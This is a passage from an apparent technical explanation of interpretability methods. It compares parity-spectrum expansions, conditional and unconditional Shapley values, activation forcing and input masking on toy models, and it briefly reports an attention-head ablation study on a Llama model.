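The two formulas in the table agree on every pattern that can occur. In ±1 coding, the first is (x3 - x4)/2, which has no interaction between the neurons, and the second is (1 + x3 - x4 - x3x4)/4, which has one. If we force the impossible pattern, the network returns -1, which supports the first formula. This result reflects the output layer's weights, but no input to the network could reveal the difference between the formulas, so whether the two neurons "interact" affects the network's behaviour only if someone alters its activations. In the four-point example, by contrast, a new observation could show that the model uses X3 rather than X4.

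It is hard to know which patterns are impossible in a deep network, because some input may produce a pattern that never appears in a large dataset.

Forcing such patterns is reasonable when studying an altered network. Butler and colleagues switched off random subsets of 96 attention heads in three layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads, and measured accuracy on 120 history questions. They used ProxySPEX with 5,000 subsets to choose which heads to keep. The resulting models answered new questions more accurately than models whose heads were chosen by a regression on single heads. Someone who wants to remove heads needs to know how the network behaves without them, even if it never enters those states on its own.

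To understand the unaltered network, an analyst can instead mask the input and record the resulting hidden pattern. Every recorded pattern then comes from an actual input, as does the strength of each neuron, so the analyst does not have to invent the strengths. Masking can separate neurons that match only because the original data contain no examples where they differ. It does not remove redundancy that the network's structure imposes, and for the affected neurons the choice between equivalent expansions remains a convention.

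### Which question each choice answers

The table shows the results of applying four approaches to the two models. The Shapley values are for the all-ones input, and the unconditional ones use the four observed rows as the background.

| Approach | Question | X3 model | X1X2 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected spectrum | Which parities match the output on the data, if unobserved outputs count as zero? | Eight coefficients of 1/8 | The same |
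| Conditional Shapley values | Which features help to predict the output in data like these? | 5/12 each for X3 and X4, 1/12 each for X1 and X2 | The same |
| Unconditional Shapley values | Which features change this model's output when set separately? | 1 for X3 | 1/2 each for X1 and X2 |
| Spectrum from the full cube | Which function does the model compute when all inputs count equally? | 1 on {3} | 1 on {1,2} |

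Only the last two approaches can show which variables a model uses, and both do so by running it on inputs outside the data. Four observed rows are enough as a background for the unconditional Shapley values because mixing the rows' features creates new inputs. For example, taking X1 and X2 from the first row and the other features from the second gives (1,1,-1,-1,1), an input on which the two models disagree.
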